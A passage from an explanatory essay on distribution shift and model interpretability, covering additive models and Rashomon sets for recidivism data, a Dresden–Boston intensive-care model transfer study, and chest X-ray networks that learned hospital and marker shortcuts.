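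The overall ranking adds up each algorithm's rank on six criteria, and the EBM wins with 12.5 points to XGBoost's 13 (lower is better). One criterion rewards using more inputs, which makes sense for finding bias, but without it XGBoost would win by 9 points to 11.5. Caruana, a co-author, also helped develop the EBM. In their summary, Chang and colleagues limit the recommendation to "the kinds of problems and dataset sizes we worked with".

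### Comparing fits and adding error bars

An easy precaution is to fit several kinds of GAM and compare them. If the race effect appears in some and not in others, the source data probably don't determine whether there is one. Running all the models on target inputs, which doesn't require outcomes, also identifies the people whose predictions depend on the choice of model. In the invented example, those are the members of group A in the south and the members of group B in the north.

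*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compared four ways of fitting additive models and found that their curves agreed closely on its benchmark. It concluded that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not fully converged on the best fit, except when inputs are strongly correlated and the way to divide an effect between them remains undetermined. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the algorithms share a tendency, such as a preference for few inputs.

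Another option is to draw error bars from resampled data, as Caruana and colleagues did for pneumonia, but these bars can be much too narrow. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated datasets with 1,000 cases and 5 to 20 inputs. The EBM's 95% intervals, based on 250 resamples, contained the true value only 29% to 51% of the time. Their own method averages the boosted trees instead of summing them, which lets them calculate the uncertainty mathematically. Its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time and were five to seven times as wide. So far the method applies only to numerical outcomes, and the researchers leave yes-or-no outcomes such as reoffending to future work.

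Even perfect error bars would show only how much a curve would change if the same algorithm were trained on new data from the same population. An algorithm that gives race a weight of zero on every resample will produce a flat line with a very narrow error bar, even though another algorithm would divide the effect among the features differently.

### Penalizing redundant terms

In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) instead change the fitting so that it favors one division. They add a penalty equal to the average absolute correlation between pairs of terms, multiplied by a strength that the user chooses. Each correlation measures how closely two terms' contributions move together across all the cases. In the invented county, the split model would receive the full penalty because its two terms are perfectly correlated. The race and neighborhood models would receive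 none, since one term in each is always zero.

On Californian house prices, the penalty reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and made each input's importance more consistent across 60 random starts, but it raised the prediction error by about 10%.

Consistency is useful, but a model can consistently divide an effect between inputs in the wrong way. In a simulation where two inputs were identical, the penalized model used one or the other arbitrarily. When their correlation was 0.9, it usually used the input that affected the outcome. The penalty could even make bias harder to detect, because it might move a racial effect entirely into zip code. Siems and colleagues note that the penalty doesn't directly force a model to use fewer inputs, but they did not test its effect on fairness.

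Zhang and colleagues found a further weakness by simulating two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 whose effects interacted. A stronger penalty made the two fitted terms less correlated, but the terms still depended on each other nonlinearly, so a reader couldn't isolate either input's contribution. They suggest a penalty that also detects nonlinear dependence. *The Quadrilateral Loss* proposes combining the existing penalty with its own penalty on interactions, but doesn't test the combination.

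### Studying all the good models

The most thorough response is to describe every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one, a collection called the Rashomon set. If L* is the lowest achievable loss, the set contains every model of a given type with a loss of at most (1 + ε)L*, where ε is a small tolerance such as 0.01. In the invented county, the set would include all three models, and the size of the race term would range from 0 to at least 0.41. Reporting that range would be less misleading than showing any single plot.

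*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to approximate the set of good models for GAMs whose curves are step functions. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, each model is a list of step heights, and the good lists form a rounded region in a space with many dimensions. The program fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside that region. It can then quickly find an input's smallest and largest importance among the good models, or the good model closest to a curve that an expert has drawn. For the COMPAS data, fitting the ellipsoid took about a minute and a half.

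The method can also check whether a jump is real. In one set of intensive-care data, 7,012 of 10,000 sampled models had a sudden drop at the same point in the P/F curve, but some of the others had a sudden rise there. Only about three patients fell in that narrow range, so the curve could drop or rise with almost no effect on how well the model fit the data. Zhong and colleagues also found that EBMs refitted on resampled data were too similar to each other to represent the whole set, which is another reason to distrust error bars computed by resampling.

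Studies of the Broward County records suggest that the effect of race is hard to pin down. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, found good models that did not use race, and race tended to matter only in models that made little use of criminal history. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) examined models of the COMPAS score itself. Scrambling race and sex together raised a good model's loss by between 0% and 56%, depending on the model, so an analysis of a single model could have produced either extreme.

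The answer also depends on which types of model the search includes. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) searched across several types, including neural networks, boosted trees and logistic regression, and kept the models within 5% of the best score. Among good decision trees for the COMPAS data, the importance of having no prior offenses was usually close to either zero or the maximum, but it was moderate for most models in the mixed set. The range of importance found for one type of model can therefore be misleading, even if it looks complete.

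These sets are becoming easier to compute. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) recovers almost the entire set of good sparse decision trees using orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects near-optimal sparse linear models, which in one experiment showed that two correlated inputs were nearly interchangeable. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) calculates ranges of importance that also allow for relevant but unrecorded inputs.

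Someone still has to interpret the results, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a person may struggle to take in so many possible models. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing experts several models instead of one, because experts may know which inputs have a causal role. In the invented county, they would need to know why people in the north reoffend more often, which can't be learned from the county's own records.

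## Two intensive care units: comparing what models learn in Dresden and Boston

In the invented county, only outcomes from a second place could show which model was right. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses real outcomes from two places. The researchers trained the same types of model separately on intensive-care records from Dresden and Boston, tested each model on the other hospital's records, and compared the relationships the models had learned.

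The Dresden data cover 25,062 patients in the university hospital's surgical and anesthetic intensive care units between 2004 and 2023. The Boston data are 94,458 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2022. The models predicted three outcomes: death in intensive care, a stay of at least seven days, and a return to intensive care within 72 hours of leaving.

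Every model used the same 28 inputs, such as age, heart rate and common blood tests. Bohlen and colleagues averaged each measurement over the first 24 hours of the stay, or the last 24 hours when predicting readmission. They converted the units to match and filled gaps with values from similar patients. They left out medications, other treatment choices and reasons for admission because these are more likely to vary between hospitals.

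Four of the six models were transparent: a logistic regression, a decision tree, an EBM, and a second GAM called IGANN, which builds its curves from simple neural networks. The two opaque models were XGBoost and a larger neural network.

### Comparing the curves

To see where the hospitals differ, Bohlen and colleagues fitted an EBM at each one and plotted both curves for an input on the same axes, with histograms of the two hospitals' patients. If the curves have the same shape, the relationship probably holds at both hospitals. If they diverge where both hospitals have plenty of patients, a model from one hospital will probably make inaccurate predictions for patients at the other. This method needs outcome data from both hospitals.

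The table covers the six inputs they discuss for predicting death. The gap is the difference between the two means, divided by a typical standard deviation for that input.

| Input | Mean, Boston | Mean, Dresden | Gap | Missing, Boston | Missing, Dresden | Learned relationship with death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 85.5 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | Same |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in the blood (mmHg) | 41.2 | 40.9 | 0.0 | 52% | 0.3% | Same |
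| Glasgow Coma Scale (3 to 15) | 12.2 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 56% | Same direction, weaker in Dresden |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood (mmHg) | 134.5 | 96.1 | 1.0 | 53% | 0.4% | U-shaped in Boston, weak in Dresden |
| Inspired oxygen (%) | 54.7 | 30.7 | 1.9 | 46% | 1% | Opposite |
| Albumin (g/dL) | 3.16 | 2.98 | 0.3 | 73% | 29% | Opposite |

At both hospitals, the risk of death is lowest at a heart rate of 70 to 80 and a carbon dioxide pressure of about 40, and rises on either side. These curves match established medical knowledge, so it makes sense that they transfer. The carbon dioxide curves agree even though Boston has no measurement for half of its patients and Dresden has one for nearly all of them, so a large difference in recording habits doesn't always change what a model learns.

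The Glasgow Coma Scale measures consciousness, and its lowest score is 3. Dresden has more patients with a 3, and Bohlen and colleagues suspect that the hospitals score sedated patients differently. If some of the patients with a 3 are merely sedated, a low score is a weaker sign of danger.

### Inspired oxygen

Inspired oxygen is the percentage of oxygen in the air a patient breathes. Room air contains 21%, and doctors usually give more to patients whose lungs are failing. In Dresden, the models learned that more inspired oxygen goes with a higher risk of death, as one would expect, but in Boston they learned that it goes with a lower risk.

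Bohlen and colleagues attribute the lower values in Dresden to its practice of recording 21% for patients who breathe room air. That practice alone could reverse the relationship. In an invented example, two hospitals have identical patients and deaths. Hospital A enters 21% for room air, while hospital B leaves the field blank, and a program later fills the blanks with the average of the recorded values.

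| Patients | Deaths | Value at hospital A | Value at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 breathing room air | 10 (2%) | 21% | Blank, filled in as 48% |
| 300 on moderate extra oxygen | 45 (15%) | 40% | 40% |
| 200 on high oxygen, mostly after planned surgery | 20 (10%) | 60% | 60% |

A straight line fitted to hospital A's records slopes up, because the patients with the lowest value rarely die. At hospital B the line slopes down, because the safest patients are in the middle, where they have little influence on the slope, and patients at 40% die more often than patients at 60%. The true relationship between oxygen and death is the same at both hospitals, but P(y | x) differs for the recorded values, so this counts as concept shift.

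We don't know whether Boston's reversed relationship arose in this way, but whatever its cause, it would lead the Boston models to overestimate the risk for some of the healthiest patients in the Dresden unit. A Dresden patient on room air has a value more than two standard deviations below Boston's average, and the models predict a higher risk at that end of the range.

### Albumin

Albumin is a blood protein, and low levels usually accompany serious illness. The Boston models learned that higher albumin goes with a lower risk of death, which agrees with the medical literature. The Dresden models learned the opposite. Bohlen and colleagues suspect a confounder specific to one dataset but don't identify it. Doctors in Dresden may have given albumin infusions to their sickest patients, which would raise the measured level, but none of the 28 inputs records a treatment that could confirm this.

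Albumin levels have similar distributions at the two hospitals, so comparing the distributions alone could easily miss the problem. With this many patients, a statistical test would detect even the small gap of 0.3 standard deviations, but it would also detect the harmless gap in heart rate. Ranking the inputs by gap size wouldn't help much either, because bicarbonate (0.7) and urea nitrogen (0.6) have larger gaps than albumin. The rate of missing values differs a lot for albumin, but it differs even more for carbon dioxide pressure, whose curves agree.

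As with the recidivism records, correlated inputs are a reason for caution. When inputs are closely related, as inspired oxygen and blood oxygen pressure are, two curves may differ only because the models divided the effect between those inputs differently. But the same reversals appeared in logistic regression, the EBM and XGBoost, so they are less likely to be an artifact of one algorithm.

### Accuracy at the other hospital

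The models generally did worse on data from the intensive care unit they weren't trained on. The table gives the smallest and largest drops in AUC among the six models, in hundredths.

| Outcome | Trained in Dresden, tested in Boston | Trained in Boston, tested in Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 6.45 (logistic regression) to 11.5 (neural network) | 6.14 (logistic regression) to 10.15 (neural network) |
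| Long stay | 0.8 (logistic regression) to 8.93 (neural network) | 15.03 (logistic regression) to 20.1 (XGBoost) |
| Readmission | 1.15 (decision tree) to 9.56 (neural network) | 4.26 (logistic regression) to 9.17 (XGBoost) |

Most of these losses are larger than average for the field. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that predicted deterioration in intensive-care patients. Only 84 had tested their model at a new hospital. The average loss was 3.7 points, and about half of the models lost more than 5.

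A model that guesses at random would lose no accuracy at a new hospital, so a small loss is not enough to recommend a model. Bohlen and colleagues therefore also compared the models' AUCs at the new hospital. For predicting deaths, the EBM had the highest AUC in both directions. It had also nearly matched XGBoost at the hospital where both were trained, with 89.3 points to 89.7 in Dresden and 87.6 to 88.5 in Boston. Logistic regression had the highest AUC for long stays in both directions, and for readmission the EBM and logistic regression each led in one direction. The EBM wasn't always stable, though. For readmission, its average rank was fourth out of six when the models were ranked by how much they lost relative to their AUC at the training hospital.

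For predicting long stays, XGBoost scored 78.4 in Boston but only about 58 when transferred to Dresden, where a locally trained EBM scored 73.7. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that the length of a stay depends on hospital policy as well as the patient's health, so predictions of it are inherently harder to transfer than predictions of death.

Part of the asymmetry comes from measuring loss as the difference between a model's AUCs at the two hospitals. Long stays are harder to predict in Dresden for any model, and the best local model there scored 4.7 points lower than the best one in Boston. A very rough correction for this difference leaves a much smaller asymmetry, with losses of 10 to 15 points for models moved to Dresden and 5 to 14 points for models moved to Boston.

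AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates. In *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, a random forest kept an AUC of 0.78 on later patients but was poorly calibrated. Calibration matters for one of the uses Bohlen and colleagues propose, sharing patients fairly among nurses according to predicted risk.

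### How many local patients a hospital needs

A hospital could also train its own model. Bohlen and colleagues simulated having little data in Dresden by giving the models between 250 and 16,000 local patients. They compared training on those patients alone with training on them plus 55,832 patients from Boston. The break-even point is the number of local patients above which adding the Boston data consistently makes predictions of death worse.

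| Model | Break-even point | Approximate deaths among those patients | Approximate time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 patients | 29 | 5 months |
| EBM | 1,250 patients | 71 | 1 year |
| XGBoost | 4,250 patients | 242 | 3½ years |

The last two columns are estimates based on Dresden's 5.7% death rate and its average of about 1,250 patients a year. Adding the Boston data stopped helping logistic regression after surprisingly few Dresden deaths, only 29, or roughly one per input. At that point Boston patients still make up 99% of the combined data, so the combined model is essentially a Boston model. A logistic regression has only one weight for each input, so it cannot fit both hospitals if the relationships between the inputs and death differ.

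The break-even points compare each model with itself, so they don't imply that a logistic regression trained on 500 patients is better than an XGBoost model trained on data from both hospitals. Bohlen and colleagues recommend simple local models for small datasets, but their ranges overlap: 250 to 2,000 patients for models like logistic regression, 500 to 3,000 for models like the EBM, and over 4,500 for models like XGBoost.

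There is also a useful middle option, which is to start with the external model and adjust it. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied this with 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. For a linear model with weights β, they minimize

Σ(y − xβ)² + α‖β − β_source‖²

The sum runs over the local patients, and β_source contains the external model's weights. If α is very large, the hospital keeps the external model, and if α is zero, it trains on its own data alone. For boosted trees, the researchers keep the splits and adjust only the trees' output values.

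They found that it is best to use the external model unchanged when there are very few local patients, adjust it when there are more, and ignore it when there are many. The thresholds depend on how unusual the target hospital is. For predicting creatinine levels at a Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched one trained on the large external databases. The Dresden experiment simply pooled the data, so it may understate what a hospital can gain from Boston's records.

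### Whether simpler models transfer better

TU Dresden's announcement of the study claims that simpler models transfer better and that examining the models can show which inputs cause failures. These claims need different evidence, because a model could transfer well without anyone understanding why, and a readable model could transfer poorly but let people see exactly why.

The results support the first claim for these two hospitals. The differences between models were often statistically significant, but the tests used 25 scores per model, from five similar training sets and five similar test sets. The tests give some evidence of how reliably the EBM outperforms the neural network when models are moved between Dresden and Boston. They can't establish that the EBM would do so at a third hospital, because the study includes only one pair.

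Calibration can also hold at one new hospital and fail at another. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) examined six groups of surgical patients and found that calibration got worse as the new patients and their outcomes became less like the original ones. Good calibration at a hospital similar to the original is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated at a different kind of hospital.

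Other studies of model complexity have had more mixed results. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, including predicting deaths in intensive care. Methods that were more accurate on the source population tended to be more accurate on the target population too, and none consistently beat the baselines, which included boosted trees such as XGBoost. This is evidence against a general rule that complex models gain accuracy on the source population by losing it when the population changes. But the comparison included neither logistic regression nor the EBM, so it doesn't directly contradict the Dresden results.

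Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, did include logistic regression among the six models they used to predict deaths among neurological patients in intensive care. LightGBM, a boosted-tree program similar to XGBoost, performed best overall. Its AUC fell by only 0.04, from 0.841 in Boston to 0.801 at other American hospitals, which are probably more like Boston than Dresden is.

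The number of inputs may matter as much as the type of model. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models in Boston and tested them on 43,878 patients at 204 other American hospitals. Adding hundreds of inputs that summarized trends over 48 hours helped the tree-based models at the new hospitals, but a penalized logistic regression performed worse as inputs were added. The simple models in the Dresden study had only 28 inputs, chosen with advice from clinical experts.

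A hospital shouldn't assume that the model that was most accurate elsewhere will also be most accurate on its own patients, so the EBM and logistic regression are worth including when it compares models.

### Whether the plots explain the failures

Only the second claim matters for detecting shift. The curves did identify specific problems that an AUC could not. A hospital can tell from a 6-point drop in AUC that something is wrong, and from the inspired-oxygen plot which database field to investigate.

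But an opaque model with explanations revealed much the same thing. Bohlen and colleagues computed SHAP values for both hospitals' XGBoost models, using Dresden test patients, and the plots showed the same directions of effect as the EBM's curves, including for the problematic inputs. The problems emerged mainly from comparing the hospitals, which did not require a transparent model. The EBM's curves still have advantages, since they are exact and cover every value of an input, while SHAP plots cover only the values of the patients used to compute them. The study includes no example where these advantages changed the diagnosis.

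The plots also don't explain why the opaque models lost more performance. If XGBoost and the EBM both learned Boston's reversed oxygen relationship, both should perform worse in Dresden. Bohlen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that complex models also pick up subtle patterns specific to one dataset. This is plausible, because XGBoost can combine many inputs at once, and a plot of one input at a time may not show the combinations. But nobody has identified these patterns, so the suggestion is only an inference from the unexplained loss.

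The plots also don't show how much of the EBM's own loss comes from inspired oxygen and albumin. A slight difference in an important input may affect more predictions than a reversal in an input with little weight. One way to find out would be to retrain the models without the two inputs and see how much of the loss disappears.

Like external validation, this method misses biases that both hospitals share. Cheng and colleagues describe a troubling example that comes from decisions to withdraw life support. Doctors and families sometimes make this decision partly because a patient is deeply unconscious, so a low Glasgow Coma Scale score can lead to death through the decision as well as through the injury. A model trained on such deaths learns past decisions along with biological risk, and using its predictions to justify further withdrawals would make them self-fulfilling. If doctors in Dresden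 and Boston make similar decisions, the two hospitals' curves will agree and won't reveal this bias.

### Treatments and recording habits

Leaving out treatments was a reasonable way to make the models more portable. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. These drugs should affect blood pressure in much the same way everywhere, but their association with death depends on which patients get them, and that varies with each hospital's treatment policy.

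The exclusion of treatments was incomplete, however. Inspired oxygen is a treatment, because doctors choose how much to give, and it was one of the least stable inputs. Other measurements reflect treatment indirectly. For example, sedation lowers a patient's Glasgow Coma Scale score.

Leaving out an input can also create an apparent shift, as leaving out English proficiency did in the census data. Leaving out the reason for admission could do the same here. Dresden's patients came only from surgical and anesthetic units, so they probably had different problems from Boston's. If albumin is related to the outcome differently after major surgery, a model without the reason for admission would learn different albumin curves at the two hospitals, even if the relationship were the same at both hospitals for any given type of patient.

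Londschien and colleagues offer anchor regression as an alternative to choosing inputs by hand. It penalizes a model when its average error at any source hospital differs from zero, which discourages the model from relying on relationships that vary between hospitals. For predicting creatinine, it reduced the squared error by about 1% to 3% at several new hospitals. The method needs data from several source hospitals, so it would be of little use to someone who has only Boston's.

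Even purely physiological data reflect doctors' decisions about what to measure and when, as the pneumonia records did. Pike tested trends in the measurements separately from their frequency and timing. For a model trained in Boston, adding trends raised the AUC at the 204 other hospitals from 0.790 to 0.819. Adding frequency and timing as well left it almost unchanged at 0.818, but improved predictions for later patients in Boston from 0.870 to 0.876. When Pike trained on the many hospitals instead, measurement patterns also helped in Boston. A model may need training data with varied recording habits to learn which patterns are general.

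Agreeing on definitions doesn't solve the problem. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a model that predicted blood pressure using only inputs with identical definitions at both sites. The model explained 21% of the variation in its home data, but on 1,060 patients elsewhere it did worse than predicting the average. Inspired oxygen also has the same definition in Dresden and Boston, but the units differ in when staff record it.

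### What a hospital can check without local outcomes

Bohlen and colleagues recommend reading any external model's curves before adopting it, and point out that a small hospital can do this without access to the original training data. But to draw its own curves for comparison, the hospital needs enough local outcomes to make them reliable. A hospital with that many may not need the external model, since the EBM's break-even point was only about 1,250 patients.

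Suppose Dresden had no outcome data and wanted to use Boston's EBM. Its doctors could compare the two hospitals' histograms and read Boston's curves. They would probably catch the inspired-oxygen problem, because the curve slopes the wrong way and many local patients are at a value that is rare in Boston. They would probably miss the albumin problem, because Boston's curve matches the textbooks and the distributions look similar. If Boston imported Dresden's model instead, its doctors could catch the albumin problem immediately, because Dresden's curve conflicts with the textbooks, but they might miss the oxygen problem, because Dresden's oxygen curve looks sensible. Both faults are present in each case, but an expert without outcome data can see only the one that makes the imported curve look wrong.

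Checking whether the patients fall within the same ranges is even less informative. Bohlen and colleagues found that the two hospitals' inputs overlapped by more than 90%, which they describe as generally a good sign for transfer, but the models for long stays still lost 15 to 20 points when transferred from Boston to Dresden.

In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) trained an EBM on 15,589 stays at a hospital in Münster to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected all 85 of its terms in four hours and removed 18. Five of these involved partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots. The histograms showed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so the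 curves from earlier years no longer applied. To detect the change, the team needed only the recorded values and some knowledge of the laboratory, not new outcomes.

Inspecting the model did not clearly make it more accurate. With 80 single-input curves, it had an AUC of 0.681 on the most recent patients. Adding five pairwise terms lowered the AUC to 0.646, and removing those terms and 13 of the curves after inspection raised it to 0.680. The team dropped the pairwise terms because nobody could interpret them, and that seems to account for the recovery.

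Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge how subjective the process was. Most of the curves had at least a partial problem, and the team had trouble deciding which were bad enough to remove. They tended to construct explanations without clear evidence and were more inclined to trust the model when they found a curve hard to interpret. They expect that another team would often choose differently.

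## Chest X-rays: opaque models that learned which hospital took the image

The intensive-care models in Dresden and Boston had 28 named inputs, so a doctor could look at the curve for albumin and question it. Many networks take an X-ray as a grid of 224 by 224 brightness values, with no named inputs. The same pixel may show lung in one patient and shoulder in the next, so a doctor couldn't interpret a separate curve for each of the 50,176 pixels. Some image models predict through named concepts, but the usual ones are opaque neural networks, and researchers have to find their faults in other ways.

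In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used several of those methods on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network with about seven million parameters to detect pneumonia.

| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
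| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

The patients were very different. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labels differed too. Mount Sinai's labeling program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, so some of the gap may come from the labeling rather than the patients.

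### Testing at another hospital

Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives their AUCs on X-rays not used in training.

| Training data | Mount Sinai and NIH combined | Mount Sinai alone | NIH alone | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

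The jointly trained network's AUC fell from 0.931 on the combined test set to 0.815 in external validation in Indiana. The network scored below 0.815 at each of its two home hospitals, so the drop does not mean that it read X-rays less accurately in Indiana. The combined score is the anomaly, because mixing the two hospitals' patients produced an AUC far above what the network achieved at either one.

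The Indiana test was also weak, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the joint network's score there runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The two networks that were each trained at a single hospital did clearly worse at each other's hospital. They also scored slightly lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but those drops could easily be due to chance.

### A rule that ignores the X-ray

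After outside review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues tried a trivial rule that assigns each patient their hospital's pneumonia rate, which is high at Mount Sinai and low at NIH. This rule scored 0.861 on the combined test set without using the images.

The published counts give nearly the same figure. The two hospitals together have 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia and 138,648 without. To get the AUC, draw one X-ray at random from each group:

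- The X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai with probability 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915.
- The X-ray without pneumonia comes from NIH with probability 110,767 / 138,648 = 0.799.
- Both of these happen in 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of pairs, and the rule ranks all of those pairs correctly.
- The opposite happens in 0.085 × 0.201 = 1.7% of pairs, and the rule gets all of those wrong.
- In the other 25.2%, both X-rays come from the same hospital. They tie, which counts as half.

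AUC = 0.731 + 0.252 / 2 = 0.857

The small difference from 0.861 arises because Zech and colleagues scored the rule on the test patients only, while these counts cover everyone.

By the same arithmetic, a model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and sorted the images within each hospital as well as the joint network did (0.805 and 0.733), would score 0.929. The joint network's 0.931 is therefore about what one would expect from a mediocre pneumonia detector combined with a very good hospital detector.

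The rule is a transparent model with one input and two possible outputs. No doctor would use it, but it makes the dataset bias obvious because anyone can see that it contains no medical information about the patient. It also gives a better baseline than the 0.5 of random guessing, and it needs only the training hospitals' names and labels. The rule doesn't prove that the network used the hospital to make its predictions, though, because a network that was excellent at recognizing pneumonia could also have scored 0.931.

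### Recognizing the hospital from the image

A network can exploit a hospital's pneumonia rate only if it can tell which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues tested whether this was possible by training another network, a domain classifier, to identify the hospital system. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. A domain classifier can also serve as a formal test for shift.

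Zech and colleagues made activation maps to see which parts of an image identified the hospital. The network's last convolutional layer divides an image into a 7 by 7 grid. They applied the final weights to each of the 49 regions separately to calculate how strongly each region alone indicated NIH. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to predict NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, partly because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because most of the image contained clues. The researchers suspect these clues come from subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

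These maps explain the network that identifies the hospital. They show that almost every part of the image contained clues to the hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used those clues.

A network could even identify which department within Mount Sinai took an image, correctly classifying all 5,805 inpatient and all 449 emergency-department images in its test set. The researchers discovered why only by looking through the images by hand. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colors. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network trained only on this hospital's images could have learned to diagnose pneumonia partly from the scanner.

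Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tried to separate the effect of the hospital from that of the X-ray machine. They trained a COVID-19 network on 300 X-rays from one model of Fujifilm machine at a Spanish hospital. At a second hospital, the AUC fell by 0.098 on images from the same Fujifilm model, by 0.189 on images from a Carestream machine, and by 0.335, to chance level, on images from a General Electric machine. They attribute the last drop mainly to the General Electric machine's response function, which relates X-ray exposure to brightness linearly instead of logarithmically. That machine also processes its images differently, and each test set had only 94 images, so the study can separate the causes only roughly. Still, the results suggest that a hospital could cause a damaging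 shift just by buying a new X-ray machine.

### Whether the diagnosis relies on the hospital

A network can encode the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. Suppose one number in a network's last hidden layer tracks the hospital and another tracks cloudiness in the lungs. If the first number has zero weight in the diagnosis, someone could identify the hospital from that layer with perfect accuracy, yet the hospital would have no effect on any diagnosis.

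Separating the two requires changing the link between hospital and disease and checking whether diagnostic performance changes. Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, pneumonia affected 5% of patients and was equally common in men and women. Only its distribution between the hospitals varied. The table also gives the AUC that a rule using only the hospital would get at each set's pneumonia rates, calculated like the 0.857 above.

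| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Hospital-only rule | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network performed about as well on their images as on images from Indiana. The more the pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the network did on their images, because it was using the hospital to predict pneumonia. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the improvement can't be explained just by one hospital's cases being easier to spot.

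The evidence that this made the network worse in Indiana is weaker. The scores there decline, but with 39 pneumonia cases, the 95% intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the original data, pneumonia was about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, so the hospital strongly predicted pneumonia there too.

### COVID-19 data with a different source for each diagnosis

In 2020 many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. On such data, a rule that uses only the source has an AUC of 1.

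DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images of patients without COVID-19. The resulting networks lost about half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also performed much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team had published them.

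DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gap. The first was that the network was too complex, but a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network had just as large a gap. (Logistic regression did better in the Dresden study, but its inputs there were measurements such as heart rate.) The second was concept shift, since published images of COVID-19 probably show visible disease more often than images of everyone who tests positive. The team relabeled the Spanish data so that only patients with visible signs counted as positive, and the gap remained.

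To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to a prediction. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges. The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. The effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. Because the lungs were unchanged, this is direct evidence that the networks relied on the markers.

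DeGrave and colleagues also note that a shortcut based on a patient's sex could survive external validation, because a network can recognize sex in X-rays from a hospital outside its training data. If men in both datasets have COVID-19 more often, the network can use sex to score well at both. They judge that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure how much of the half that survived external validation came from shared shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. This could work on records from every hospital but fail on a new patient in the emergency room, who has no tube yet.

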